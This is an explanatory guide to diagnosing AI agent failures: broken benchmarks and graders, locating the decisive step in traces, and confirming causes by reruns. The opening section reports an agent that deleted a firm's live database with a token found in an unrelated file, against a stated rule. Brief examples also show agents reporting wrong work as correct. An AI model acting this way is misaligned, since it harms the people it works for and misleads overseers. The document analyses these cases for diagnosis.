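PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database this way on April 24, 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data.

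The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a way into Railway's systems and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database with one request.

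| What the model did | What the product allowed |
|---|---|
| It chose to delete a volume without asking | Cursor ran the command |
| It used a token that Crane had created for another purpose | The token was in a readable file and gave access to the whole account |
| It didn't check which system the volume belonged to | Railway's programming interface accepted the request without asking for confirmation |
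| It gave an irreversible command | The interface deleted at once, although Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action |

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what happened, because a model can give a false account of its own work. The deletion request is better evidence, and the two companies agree on what it contained.

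The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. The rule, as the agent quoted it, covers commands in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, so applying it to a storage volume requires a broader reading. But even a perfectly worded rule would not have removed the token. Crane argues that instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that access controls must enforce the limits.

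Crane and Railway disagree about those controls and about the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single environment, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also understood that Railway kept the backups on the deleted volume, while Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway held separate copies for disasters. Railway did recover the data, so Abdelwahab is probably right that usable copies existed. Crane was writing before the recovery, when PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was reconstructing bookings from payment records.

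A token that worked only in staging would have protected the live database whichever model was running. It is less certain that a different model would have avoided the deletion, because nobody has published a rerun with one. But models differed widely in OpenAI's test of whether they exceed their authority, so a different model might well have stopped to ask. The deletion was therefore probably a failure of both the model and the product.

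Railway has since made its programming interface match its website. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers now have 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through either.

### Whether the task was solvable

A task can be impossible because a file is missing, a website has changed or the instructions leave out a requirement. People and language models reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before release, and its developers also looked for ways to cheat. Within months, more than 50 user reports of defects were open. Buchanan and colleagues investigated and revised 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1.

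In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions didn't match the grading program. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but the grader also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. Twelve tasks depended on something outside the benchmark that had changed, such as a software package or a web page. Eight had problems with memory, time or other features of the environment. Some tasks had more than one defect.

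The most direct check is to run a known correct solution in the agent's environment. If that solution fails, the task, the environment or the grader is broken. The check should use the same machines as the test, because a task may work on one set-up and not on another. The research organization Epoch AI, for example, runs only the 484 of *SWE-bench Verified*'s 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

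For office work, a person can try the task with only the files and permissions the agent had. If a bookkeeper can't find an invoice's total in the folder, the agent's failure to find it isn't evidence against the model.

### Whether the grader rejected correct work

A known correct solution shows that the grader accepts at least one answer to a task, but the grader may still reject other correct answers. This happened on several Terminal-Bench tasks, and pass rates rose sharply after repairs, mostly to the grading program.

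| Task | Pass rate in version 2.0 | Pass rate in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The old results made agents look almost incapable of the first five tasks. But in the last task, the broken environment left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so the grader had been passing bad work.

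Across all 28 tasks, the average pass rate rose from about 35% to 48%, which added roughly four points to the score on the whole benchmark. Individual agents' scores moved by as much as 12 points, but no agent's rank among the 19 tested changed by more than three places. The old version therefore ranked agents reasonably well but was poor at measuring how often they succeeded, which a team needs to know to decide whether an agent can work unattended.

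OpenAI found a larger problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that companies had widely used since August 2024 to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

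In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three fixes.

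About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. The best model at the time was failing 19%. The problems it failed were not necessarily the flawed ones, but there was clearly little room left for a higher score to reflect better programming.

Models could still pass some of the flawed problems if they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. A model that didn't recall the parameter could write an equally good solution and fail. If a team replaced that model with GPT-5.2, the failure would disappear, and the team would blame the model when the fault was in the test.

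OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Converting a benchmark to a new format can also introduce faults (see "Measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute").

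### When the grader is a model

Many office tasks have no exact answer for a program to check, so another language model grades them. Koc and colleagues tested ShellBench's judging model by having people grade a sample of its decisions without knowing its verdicts. Each decision covered one criterion, such as whether a note respected a diner's allergy, and the researchers could settle on a human verdict for 278 of them.

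| Judge's verdict | Decisions | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, all criteria | 198 | 186 (94%) |
| Fail, all criteria | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Pass, safety criteria only | 84 | 81 (96%) |
| Fail, safety criteria only | 17 | 10 (59%) |

One in five of the judge's fail verdicts was wrong. For safety criteria, seven of the 17 were wrong, although with so few cases the true rate could be much lower or higher. The safety failure rate reported earlier, 11.2% of otherwise correct attempts, may therefore be too high.

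These errors have a large effect because an attempt has to meet every criterion to pass. If the judge fails 10% of all criteria and its verdicts are as accurate as in the sample, it wrongly fails about 2.3% of the criteria that an agent has met. On a task with eight criteria, it would then fail a flawless attempt about 17% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Wrong passes raise the pass rate, and Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole attempts, so nobody knows how far off the overall rate is.

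The best place to look for such an error is a failed attempt with only one failed criterion, because a single wrong verdict would have changed the result. A person can review 20 of these attempts in an afternoon. The reviewer should also read some passes, because 12 of the 198 passes in the sample were wrong.

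## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once a team has ruled out faults in the service, the settings and the test, it has to find the step where the attempt went wrong. This is hard because a long attempt can contain dozens of steps, several of them mistaken, and most of the mistakes may have been harmless.

### What a trace has to contain

| Record | What an investigator can check with it |
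|---|---|
| The exact input to every model call | Whether a rule, clause or earlier result reached the model |
| The model's raw output | What the model requested, before the harness interpreted it |
| The call that the harness ran | Whether the harness changed or dropped the request |
| The tool's full result | Whether the harness cut anything before passing it on |
| Settings and versions | Whether the run differs from earlier, successful ones |
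| The final state of the environment | Whether the work is right, whatever the closing message claims |

A chat log, which contains only what the user and the agent wrote to each other, has almost none of this. For the cleaning contract, it would contain the letter but not the model's input, so the investigator couldn't tell whether the model ignored the first-year exception or never received it.

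In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs whose logs recorded the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They concluded that developers could not reliably locate the error in at least 21% of them. They then built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete traces. A judging model that could search the whole trace correctly identified the faulty step in 30% of runs. Its accuracy fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when it also lacked the description of the system and its settings.

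The inputs can be collected without rewriting the agent. Chen and colleagues put a small program between each agent and its model to copy every request and reply.

A team that wants to restart a run from the middle also needs saved copies of the environment, and it can be easy to miss that these are incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies of a state always behaved like one another when started with the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence. But they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved copies left out the current position in the random sequence. When the researchers saved that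 position too, every copy matched the original.

### The decisive error

The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If τ is the original run and τ(t) is the run that follows from correcting the mistake at step t, the decisive error is at

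t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

Everything before step t stays as it was, and the later steps follow from the correction.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier, Halden, for June. Halden sent an invoice for €1,450 and, a week later, a corrected one for €1,300. The agent's instructions are to check the amount against the latest invoice before paying.

| Step | What the agent does | |
|---|---|---|
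| 1 | Searches the inbox for "Haldon" and finds nothing | First mistake |
| 2 | Searches for "Halden" and finds both emails | |
| 3 | Opens only the older email and records €1,450 as the amount due | Decisive error |
| 4 | Looks up Halden's bank details | |
| 5 | Checks the amount against the older invoice and confirms it | |
| 6 | Pays €1,450 | |
| 7 | Opens Halden's account statement, which lists a credit of €150 | Failure becomes visible |
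| 8 | Reports that it has paid the June invoice correctly | |

Correcting the spelling in step 1 would have avoided one search, but the firm would still have overpaid. If the agent had opened the corrected invoice in step 3, it would have recorded €1,300 and the remaining steps could have proceeded as planned. Correcting step 5 or 6 would also have prevented the overpayment, but step 3 comes earlier. The firm had already paid by step 7, so an investigator who looked only at the statement would find nothing to correct there.

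TraceElephant uses a different rule, which would pick step 5. It chooses the point where failure became inevitable, and if a later step was supposed to catch an earlier mistake, it chooses the missed check. Both answers are useful because they lead to different fixes. Choosing step 3 suggests listing the newest invoice first, while choosing step 5 suggests having ordinary code compare the payment with the latest invoice. But if a team mixes the two rules, it can't compare its counts.

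Some failures have no step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and looked for a database change that made the correct result unreachable. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. The agent was weak, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, so a stronger one might fail differently. When a run simply stops, asking why the agent stopped makes more sense than searching for a step that ruled out success.

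If the agent sometimes passes the task it failed, comparing the failed run with a successful one can shorten the search. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reruns a task until there is one success and one failure, matches the steps that do the same thing in both, and tests only the steps where the failed run differs from the successful one. An agent that passes 40% of its attempts needs two or three tries on average to produce the successful run. For Halden, the comparison would lead to step 3, where the successful run opens the other email. Somebody would still have to correct that step and rerun the task to confirm that it caused the failure.

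### How often models find the right step

Reading traces is slow, so researchers have tried using models to do it. Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for this, Who&When, with their definition. It has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which agents with different jobs, such as browsing the web or opening files, take turns. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels at first and settled those by discussion.

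The researchers then gave the runs to GPT-4o, now an old model. It identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. These were the best results for agent and step, but picking a step at random would have been right about 11.6% of the time. On runs of more than 90 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero.

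Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on Who&When in October. They also tried probes on small open models. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each step. After training on labeled runs, the probe scores every step of a new run, and the step with the highest score is the predicted point of failure. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a more elaborate classifier on the internal states of a larger open model.

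| Method, on Who&When | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best result in 2025 | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of three prompts | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The best scores for finding the step where a run went wrong are about 52% on short runs and 39% on long ones. Zheng and colleagues' reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one long run changes the long-run score by 3.6 points, and the order of the top models is uncertain. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

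Probing Qwen2.5-7B's internal states located the failing step more than three times as often as prompting the model did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models encode the information needed to find the error but don't include it in their answers. The comparison favors the probes, though, because they were trained on labeled failures from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. The probes may have learned what decisive steps in these runs usually look like, without checking one step against another. Probes also require access to a model's internal states, but a firm whose agent runs on a closed model could still use one by running the trace through a separate open model.

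### Why some accuracy figures are much higher

ReCast scores 91.4% on another benchmark, Who&When Pro. The benchmark's developers created 12,326 failed runs by injecting an error at a chosen step and letting the agent continue, so they knew where each one went wrong without having experts read it. But injected errors can leave marks that natural ones don't.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such marks in two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95–100% of runs, even though it read each step's reasoning separately and so couldn't have noticed that one step contradicted another. In one of these systems, which plays text games, the written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%. When they filled in plausible reasoning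 for the later steps, those models lost 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which weren't trained on the runs, lost at most 9.

The AFTraj benchmark includes both injected errors and failures that agents produced on their own. On the injected errors, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step scored 65.7%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On 55 of the agents' own failures, GPT-4.1 scored 54.5% and the classifier 20.0%. Xu and Gao's audit doesn't include ReCast, so it's unclear whether ReCast's 91.4% depends on similar marks. ReCast's scores on Who&When are a better guide for a firm, because a firm's agents make their own mistakes.

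### Whether a failure has only one decisive step

These accuracy figures all depend on each run having one right answer. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a failure can have several valid attributions. If one analyst expects an agent to search the web first and another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code, they will blame different steps.

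For the MP-Bench benchmark, three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. MP-Bench ranks the steps of each run by how many experts marked them. The model being tested reads the run three times, and the steps are ranked again by how many times the model marked them. The score measures how closely the two rankings match, with the most weight on the top of the list, and a perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings.

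In and colleagues infer that models seemed bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their evidence doesn't establish that. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may be about how bad a step must be to count, and some of the marks may be wrong. A ranking also earns partial credit, so a score of 0.79 can't be compared with an accuracy of 52%. But the disagreement is hard to dismiss. The experts who labeled TraceElephant were looking for a single step, and their agreement before discussion was only 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Halden run, steps 3 and 5 are both defensible answers, and a judge that picks either gives the firm useful information.

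### What a failure label can and can't settle

A team that reads many traces will want names for what it finds. The best-known list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Experts read 150 traces and grouped the failures they found, instead of starting from a fixed list. They ended up with 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

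- System design, such as an agent that ignores the task's instructions or has no rule for when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another has told it.
- Verification, such as approving a wrong result.

Annotators apply these labels consistently. Cemri and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 between them. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of cases on which two people agree and c is the share expected by chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree on 94% of cases. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that a model assigning the labels reached a kappa of 0.77 with the experts. Cemri's team used the taxonomy for more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks.

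But two people who agree that an agent approved a wrong result can both be wrong about whether this caused the run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the label "incorrect verification" fitted 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fitted 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue more generally that labelling a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

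Correctly labeling the cause of a failure doesn't determine how to fix it, or whether it was a model failure, a product failure or a joint one. Step 5 of the Halden run is a clear case of incorrect verification. A more careful model might have opened the newer email. A harness that put the latest invoice into the model's input at that step might have worked just as well, and so might a payment tool that rejected any amount that didn't match that invoice.

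Cemri and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models will not be enough and that good results also depend on how a system is organized. They tried two design changes, which improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. These gains are evidence that product repairs help, but they don't rule out that a better model would also have helped, and models have improved a great deal since 2025.

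### When to trust a judging model, and how many traces to read

A judging model is more useful for sorting many failures than for explaining one. On the long runs in Who&When, all three ways of using GPT-4o correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, but they were usually wrong about the exact step where a run failed. A team with 500 failed runs can use a judge to decide which part of the system to examine first.

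The judge does better when it gets the full trace and, where there is one, the correct answer, which raised step accuracy on TraceElephant from 26% to 30%. Using several models from different companies also helps. On MP-Bench's long runs, three different models that each read the trace once scored 0.50 together, while the best single model scored 0.44 after reading it three times. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judging models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same material, so a team that used only one would not know the case was doubtful.

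Early errors need particular care because a wrong assumption at step 2 can look sensible until step 20. In one of TraceElephant's systems, the judge found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those that occurred in the first third.

People should read the trace themselves when the failure was expensive, when the judges disagree, or before the team makes an expensive change, such as replacing the model. They should also read a random sample of the other failures, because a judge may overlook the same kind of error every time. To choose the sample size, they can reuse the earlier formula for the chance of seeing no failures in n test runs, (1 − f)^n. Here it gives the chance that a sample of n failures includes none with a particular cause, where f is the share of failures that have that cause.

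| Share of failures with this cause | Traces to read for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

About 30 failed runs is therefore a reasonable start. The experts who labeled MP-Bench took about 14 minutes for a short run and 31 for a long one, so one person would need between 7 and 16 hours to label 30. If 12 of the 30 have the same cause, that cause probably accounts for between 25% and 58% of all failures. This is precise enough to decide what to repair first, but not to choose between two causes of similar frequency.

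A firm without a grader doesn't know which of its runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using an automatic monitor to rank runs by how unusual they look, so that people can read the most suspicious first. This finds failures faster than reading runs at random, but the runs at the top of the list are not a fair sample, so a team shouldn't use them to estimate what share of failures each cause accounts for.

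Having a second person read ten of the 30 traces independently would show how much the labels depend on the reader. The team should also read about ten successful runs. If the agent skips a check in most of those as well as in the failed runs, skipping it probably didn't cause the failures.

The firm can then test the judge on the 30 labeled traces. It should compare the judge's score with that of a rule that always names the last step, because in Naagarajan and Streif's tests such a rule matched the label 67–96% of the time. If the judge can't beat that rule on the firm's own failures, the firm has no reason to pay for it.

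## Confirming the cause by changing one part and running again

Finding a suspicious step in a trace doesn't prove what caused the failure. Suppose the trace of the €1,300 payment that should have been €1,450 shows that the model left out the tax when it filled in a tool argument described only as "amount". The vague description may have caused the error, or the model may tend to leave out tax regardless. To find out, an investigator can go back to the moment before the payment, change one thing, and count how often the agent then pays the right amount.

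### The procedure

1. Restore the files, databases and conversation to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Run the unchanged agent from there 20 times, restoring the state before each run. Its pass rate is the baseline.
3. Make one change and run the agent 20 more times from the same state.
4. Compare the two pass rates, and undo the change before trying another.

The runs need a test copy of the payment system, or the supplier will receive a lot of money.

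All the restored parts have to come from the same moment. If the conversation stops before the payment but the bank's records already contain it, the agent may conclude that its work is done. *Belayer* (2026) also warns against rebuilding an uncertain state by repeating the agent's actions, because this can duplicate their effects. Saved copies avoid this problem and are quick to make and restore. *RippleCP* (2026) reports that saving a coding agent's workspace took about 4 seconds on average and restoring it about 10, although the copies did not include running processes.

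If the state was not saved, the investigator may be able to rebuild it from the trace. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the agent and feed it the recorded replies of the model and tools up to the chosen step, stopping if any request differs from the original. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of these runs, compared with 68.0% of runs that started the task from scratch.

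The investigator should also check the restored state before the model acts. *SecondChance* (2026) does this by comparing recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of data). The final grade is too crude for this check. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment with random tool failures, many restored runs diverged from the original, but the final grade never changed.

The right baseline depends on what the investigator changes. A new tool description affects what the model decides at the suspected step, so the baseline must have the unchanged agent make that decision again. If the investigator corrects the action itself, by putting €1,450 into the call, the baseline should repeat the original €1,300 call and let the agent continue, in case it notices the error later.

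*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this second kind of baseline in a simulated online shop. In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. The agent succeeded in all five continuations with a corrected email and in one of five with the original. One model instead proposed changing the refund in the previous step. That lowered successes from three of five to none, presumably because the refund had been right.

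### Why one successful rerun proves nothing

If the unchanged agent passes 20% of its reruns, a change that has no effect will still appear to work one time in five when tested with a single rerun. An investigator who tries three such changes, with one rerun each, has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of seeing at least one appear to work.

Such lucky recoveries are common. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7% succeeded, even though they had chosen failures that rarely went away when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action. Runs that succeeded once can also fail by chance. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 of the tasks failed at least once. A single failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a repair.

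A rerun can pass even if the original fault remains. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The web pages it retrieved didn't contain the weather records. In a rerun, the agent answered 30% and said it had relied on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

The investigator should count the successful traces and also read some of them. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes a system that, before testing a repair, records the conditions for accepting it, and then checks that the edit took effect. In one of the paper's examples, the guidance the model needed existed but was switched off. Rewording it would have made no difference, and an investigator might have wrongly blamed the model.

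### Which changes to try first

It makes sense to start with the cheapest changes.

| Change, from cheapest to most expensive | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| Correct the input | State in the conversation that the supplier is owed €1,450 including tax |
| Reword a tool description or an instruction | Describe the argument as "total to pay, including tax" |
| Change a setting | Raise the reasoning effort |
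| Change the code of the harness or tool | Reject an amount that doesn't match the invoice, and let the agent try again |
| Change the model | Run a stronger model with the original description |

Correcting the input works only as a test, because someone must already know the right answer. If the agent still pays €1,300, the argument's description is probably not the only problem.

A team can stop at the first change that helps enough if it only wants the agent to work. To learn whether the failure was a product failure or a joint one, it also has to try another model.

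The kind of failure gives some idea of which change will help. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, varied the model, the harness and written guidance one at a time in about 720,000 runs. Among failures in carrying out an action, a better harness rescued 33.5%, while the next-best change that kept the same model rescued 18.4%. A stronger model rescued more failures of every kind, but the researchers note that this "replaces the agent rather than repairing it".

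Jin and colleagues recommend a stronger model when knowledge is missing, but their results suggest that giving the model access to sources can also help. The small model Qwen3.5-9B answered 5% of a set of factual questions correctly, and 60% when it could request passages from the relevant sources. Many of its failures without those passages were therefore joint failures by the definitions used here.

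### An example with 20 reruns

Suppose the investigator restores the payment task and gets these results:

| Version | Correct payments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8–42% |
| Clearer tool description | 15 of 20 (75%) | 53–89% |
| Stronger model, original description | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler methods when there are few runs. If a share p of n runs pass, the limits are

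(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The unchanged agent's interval ends at 42%, below where the other two begin, so both changes almost certainly help. If the new description had no effect, a gap at least as large as 4 against 15 would occur in about one experiment in 800. Either change removes most of the failures, so this is a joint failure. The difference between 15 and 16 is far too small to show that the model change works better.

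Other results would have led to other verdicts:

| Unchanged | Clearer description | Stronger model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Joint failure |
| 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Product failure |
| 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Model failure, unless another product repair works |
| 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Unclear: try both changes together, then check the task and the grader |

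A change that yields 5 successes in 20 runs may still help, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 11% to 47%. An investigator would need about 80 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%.

When a failure is joint, the firm should choose the cheaper repair. If rewording the description takes an hour of someone's time, at perhaps €50, and the stronger model adds €0.30 to each of 20,000 invoices a year, or €6,000 a year, the firm should reword the description.

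That still leaves the agent at 75%, well short of the 91% it needs to handle payments unattended. The investigator should read the five remaining failures, which may have another cause. The firm then has to test whole jobs on many invoices, because all of these reruns began at the same step of the same job.

A stronger model may be worth its price if it also helps with other work. Jin and colleagues ran both models on 20 tasks with known answers and switched only if the stronger one scored higher. Across their benchmarks, this rule scored 57.4 points and cost 36% less than always using the stronger model, which scored 53.5. The stronger model did worse on some kinds of task, and the small trial often revealed this.

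### Systems that find and test repairs

HarnessFix, built by Chen and colleagues, automates much of this work for product repairs. It breaks a failed trace into steps and records what each one changed. It links each step to the earlier information it used, the harness rule that triggered it, and the code or prompt responsible. It then works backward from the failure to pick the responsible step, and assigns that step to one or more of seven layers of the harness, such as tools, memory or verification. It combines similar diagnoses from several runs so that a single chance failure doesn't prompt a repair.

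Next, HarnessFix chooses from a list of repair types and writes a patch that is allowed to change only certain files. It keeps the patch if the targeted failure happens less often on a separate set of validation tasks and few other tasks get worse.

One of its repairs was for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The agent had requested a payment without the required email address. The request failed, but the harness recorded the step as a success and let the agent finish. With the repair, the harness would report such errors and accept the task as complete only if the payment request existed.

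Chen and colleagues measured the results on test tasks that HarnessFix had not used for diagnosis or validation. The model was GPT-5 mini throughout.

| Benchmark | Original harness | Repaired harness |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 43.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.3% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | 36.7% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 17.6% | 26.5% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is only three of 34 tasks, but the consistent direction is encouraging. Most of the benefit depended on changing more than the prompt. On GAIA, prompt changes alone reached 50.6%, and a version without the validation check reached 55.6%.

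HarnessFix doesn't test whether a different model would also have fixed the failures. On GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.7% in the original harness, more than GPT-5 mini did in the repaired one. The model and the harness together therefore probably caused many of GPT-5 mini's failures.

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model that does the tasks also propose changes to its harness. They divide the tasks into two sets and give the model traces of failed runs from only one. They keep a change if it raises the number of passes on at least one set and lowers it on neither.

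Editing only the harness raised GLM-5's score from 44.4% to 85.0% on 180 AppWorld tasks. The edits included instructions to read every page of results before changing anything and to give a written answer only if the task was a request for information. In a task using the payment app Venmo, the original agent had read just the first page of transactions and added an unrequested answer. With the edits, it read all the pages, updated all 12 records and left the answer blank.

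On the tasks whose traces the model never received, the pass rate rose from 41.1% to 77.8%. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because results on those tasks were used to choose which edits to keep, but selection is unlikely to explain a gain of almost 37 points. The bigger concern is that the rule about written answers fits AppWorld's grader. A customer might not mind an extra sentence, so part of the gain may have little value outside the benchmark. GLM-5 also gained much less on SWE-bench Verified, from 52.0% to 55.5%.

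### Small tests of one behavior

Once a repair works, the team needs to know if a later update breaks it. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (September 2026), recommends small tests that each check one observable action, like the refund cases described earlier. Their example test gives an agent a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes only if the agent searches the web.

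They suggest starting with one recent mistake. If the task has only one sensible approach, the test can require a particular action. If it has several, the test should check the result instead, so that it doesn't penalize an unexpected but correct approach. Because results vary between runs, the team should run the tests in batches and watch the pass rate over time.

For the payment tool, a test could supply an invoice with tax and check the amount in the call. Mullen and Gunderman give no figures for how many faults such tests catch, and recommend keeping full benchmarks too. An agent could pass the weather test by searching the web but then ignore the results.

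### When a repair hides another fault

A harness patch can fix one failure without correcting the model's underlying weakness. Suppose the firm adds the instruction "pay the largest figure on the invoice". The €1,450 payment now succeeds, but the agent will overpay when an invoice lists the price before a discount. The firm can detect this by testing the patch on invoices that nobody used to design it.

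*HarnessCompass* (2026) gives an example of such a patch. Its system edited a harness using feedback from 50 tasks. Without safeguards, these edits raised the score on those tasks from 62.0% to 66.0% but lowered it on 450 other tasks from 58.4% to 55.8%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that some apparent repairs merely give the agent more attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness and 67.4% after automatic edits made without access to the tests. When the models made five attempts in the original harness and chose the best one themselves, the average rose to 72.3%. A fair test of a patch therefore gives the agent the same number of attempts with and without it.

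Held-out tasks also need to differ enough from the tasks used to develop an edit. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found edits that relied on fixed patterns in a benchmark's wording. These edits helped on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, which shared the patterns, but could fail after small changes. The firm's held-out tasks should therefore include invoices from new suppliers with unfamiliar layouts.

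Changing the model can also hide a fault. If the firm had bought the stronger model, the tool's argument would still be described only as "amount", and the failure could return when the firm moved to a cheaper model. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a strong model worked around a bug in the harness, which shows how a capable model can hide a defect. A weaker model faced a different harness defect and failed in all three trials, even though it recognized each time that its own code was not the cause. Because the bugs differed, this isn't a clean comparison of the two models.

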